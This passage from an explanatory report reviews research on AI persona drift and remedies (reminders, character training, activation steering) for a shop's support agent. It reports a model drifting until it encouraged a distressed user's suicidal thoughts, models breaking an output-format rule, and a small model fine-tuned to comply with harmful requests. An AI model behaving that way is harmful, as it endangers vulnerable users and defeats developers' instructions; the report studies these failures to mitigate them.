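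How far any one model moves is less certain, because the judges' scores differed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 over all 57 sessions. Among five judges from different model families, some found a shift in the opposite direction, and their combined result was only about 1% of the scale. All five found that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 moved more than Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Simple counts of hedging phrases, stated preferences and reply length, which need no judge, also changed in the representative session. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none, so newer models are not always steadier.

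It is also debatable how much of this counts as losing character. The models could usually still say what they were, and questions such as "Who are you?" produced an average gap of only 0.09 among six of the models that drifted. Naming a favourite language after hours of programming is little cause for concern. Some of the changes did cause practical problems. After the same session, Anthropic's models more often broke a rule to output only a single command, and several other companies' models wrote much longer replies. For the shop, the result is mainly a warning that a trait can change during ordinary work without anyone trying to change it.

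In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in the activations of three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the model's average activations when it acted as its ordinary assistant self. This gave a direction in the activations, and a model's position along that direction indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

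Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models near their usual position, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own workings moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves a model to a particular character but "only loosely tethers" it there.

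The coding study and *CONTEXTECHO* measured different things and used mostly different models, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A model can start stating preferences while its activations remain close to those of an assistant. Ding and colleagues steered a model along one direction in its activations, but this did not reproduce the change in the judge's scores. The shop can't assume that one measure of drift will detect every kind.

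Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested how a trained behaviour and a contrary prompt combine. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports how often the open model Qwen3-4B agreed to harmful requests before and after fine-tuning to accept them:

| Model | No system prompt | Prompt to refuse | Prompt to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuned to accept | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

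The prompt to refuse removed about three quarters of the trained behaviour. Neither prompt fully overrode the model's default. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default character that remains active under any character the prompt calls for. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that a small model follows system prompts imperfectly. They come from one model and one pair of prompts, and a longer prompt or one with examples might have had more effect. A developer who inherits a model trained to sound confident should still expect it to keep some of that confidence when prompted to admit uncertainty.

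### Repeating the text

The easiest remedy is to put the text back into the context near the latest message. Leins and colleagues compared five ways of doing this in their conversations with the simulated student. Four of them repeated either the whole description of the character or a two-sentence reminder, either three times on a fixed schedule or only when the ratings had moved a set distance from their starting point. In the fifth, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a correction for the symptoms that had changed.

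| Added text | Slowing of the decline | First total | Last total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Whole description, fixed schedule | 35% | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 22% | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Whole description, when drift appears | 38% | 26.2 | 12.9 |
| Short reminder, when drift appears | 27% | 26.6 | 10.6 |
| Correction for particular symptoms | 87% | 26.6 | 18.9 |

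All five helped, but none stopped the decline. Repeating the whole description worked somewhat better than the short reminder. Waiting for signs of drift gave no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, even though it led to more additions, typically four or five per conversation compared with three. Such a trigger can respond only after the behaviour has changed. For the shop, a fixed schedule is easier to build and needs no monitoring.

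The effects of the reminders were also brief. With the standard schedule, the total score fell by about 5 points over each four-turn interval without a reminder and stayed nearly level over those with one. The intervals without a reminder include the steep early decline before the first one, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. But each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, and leaving it there might have prolonged its effect.

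The 87% figure should be treated with caution because the model that wrote the corrections was given ratings for the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score. Its corrections could steer the student back towards each item on the questionnaire, whether or not the student became more convincing in other ways. A comparable monitor for the shop would send the agent a message that it had just guessed about a kettle and should check the product sheet. The developer would have to test the agent on questions that the monitor never rates to find out whether these messages restore the disposition or only correct answers about kettles.

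Ding and colleagues got a stronger result with less text. They added a short exchange of about 78 tokens just before the question. It reminded the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a reply in the right format. They also tried exchanges of the same shape about unrelated matters as placebos. These are average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions:

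| Text added | Score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder with an example | 2.91 |
| Same instruction at the start and just before the question | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between 26% and 45% of the reminder's improvement, so any orderly interruption produces part of the effect. The rest depends on the reminder's content, which includes something close to the answer. A model that has just read that it has no preferences will naturally say so when someone asks for its favourite language. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted, which suggests that it resets the model generally rather than repairing whatever had changed. Scores stayed near the top of the scale up to 100 messages after the reminder, while a restatement of the session's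 original goal lost most of its effect.

The shop could therefore have its harness repeat the instruction about uncertainty every 20 or 30 messages and after each compaction. The developer should compare this with a placebo, such as a reminder about the format of order numbers, and test the agent with questions that the reminder doesn't answer. If the agent admits that it doesn't know about the latex only when the reminder mentions materials, the developer has only repeated a rule, without restoring the disposition.

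### Training the trait in

Fine-tuning the trait into the weights removes the need to load it in every session. Maiya and colleagues begin with about ten first-person statements describing the character's traits, such as a willingness to joke about its own mistakes. A larger model reads the statements and answers a set of requests in character, while the model in training answers the same requests without seeing the statements. Training then makes answers like the larger model's more probable and answers like the smaller model's less probable. This step resembles context distillation, except that the teacher is a different model.

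In the second step, the partly trained model writes its own further material. It produces 10,000 reflections on its character, including biographies of itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself, and then trains on them. To test what this adds, the researchers had the original model answer a request in its usual manner, asked for more, and let a trained model write the follow-up. The earlier reply worked as an example of the old character. The table gives the recognition program's F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right, with a maximum of 1:

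| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both steps | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second step clearly made the characters more resistant to a single contrary example. It also added a lot of training text, so more material of the first kind might have helped too. The test stopped after one follow-up and didn't include a prompted model, so it doesn't show how well a trained or prompted character would hold up after 200 exchanges.

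Maiya and colleagues also checked whether training reached beyond the written description. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, let it answer a user, and had a judge infer its choice. Over 25,000 such choices, models trained to be loving or to care about human flourishing picked traits such as arrogance less often, although the descriptions covered only what the model should do. The shop's developer could use this method to pair "tentative" with "assertive" on questions that have no known answer and see which the model picks. The judges were also models, and the largest model had 8 billion weights, so the approach still needs a test at the scale of current commercial systems.

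The source of the training text affects how widely a behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, including agreeing with users' mistakes and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. They defined a behaviour's narrowness as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A behaviour that appears in 90% of replies under the training prompt and an average of 80% under the others has a narrowness of 10 percentage points. If the average under the others were 20%, its narrowness would be 70 points.

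Behaviours trained under a plain prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those trained under a distinctive character tended to stay confined to that character. The further the prompt moved the model's activations from their default before training, the more narrowly the behaviour spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. So if the developer wants the agent to admit uncertainty everywhere, it would be better to train it without a special character prompt. However, a fault in that training, such as excessive hedging, would spread just as widely.

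Hu and colleagues propose limiting the trained character to requests where it helps. Their system has a model answer practice requests with and without a persona, then compare the two answers in both orders. It trains on the cases where the persona's answer won and adds a gate that sends other requests to the original model. In their tests, this kept the gain in safety and style while avoiding the loss of accuracy on knowledge questions. Using this method to train a model to admit uncertainty would require checking the answers against known facts, because a model that judges its own answers might rate the confident one higher.

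A team with access to a model's activations can also adjust them directly. Lu and colleagues monitor the model's position along their assistant direction and, when it leaves the normal range, move it back to the edge of that range. This reduced harmful and bizarre replies without lowering the models' abilities. However, it only keeps a model near its general assistant character, which doesn't prevent the model from guessing about a kettle.

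None of these experiments ran all five tests on the same trait. The shop's developer can run them all on three versions of the agent: one with the text in its system prompt, one with the text repeated on a schedule, and one trained on the trait with no text. The trained version should pass the new-session test automatically, but the developer still has to test it with the long session, the insistent customer and a system prompt that tells it to sound sure.
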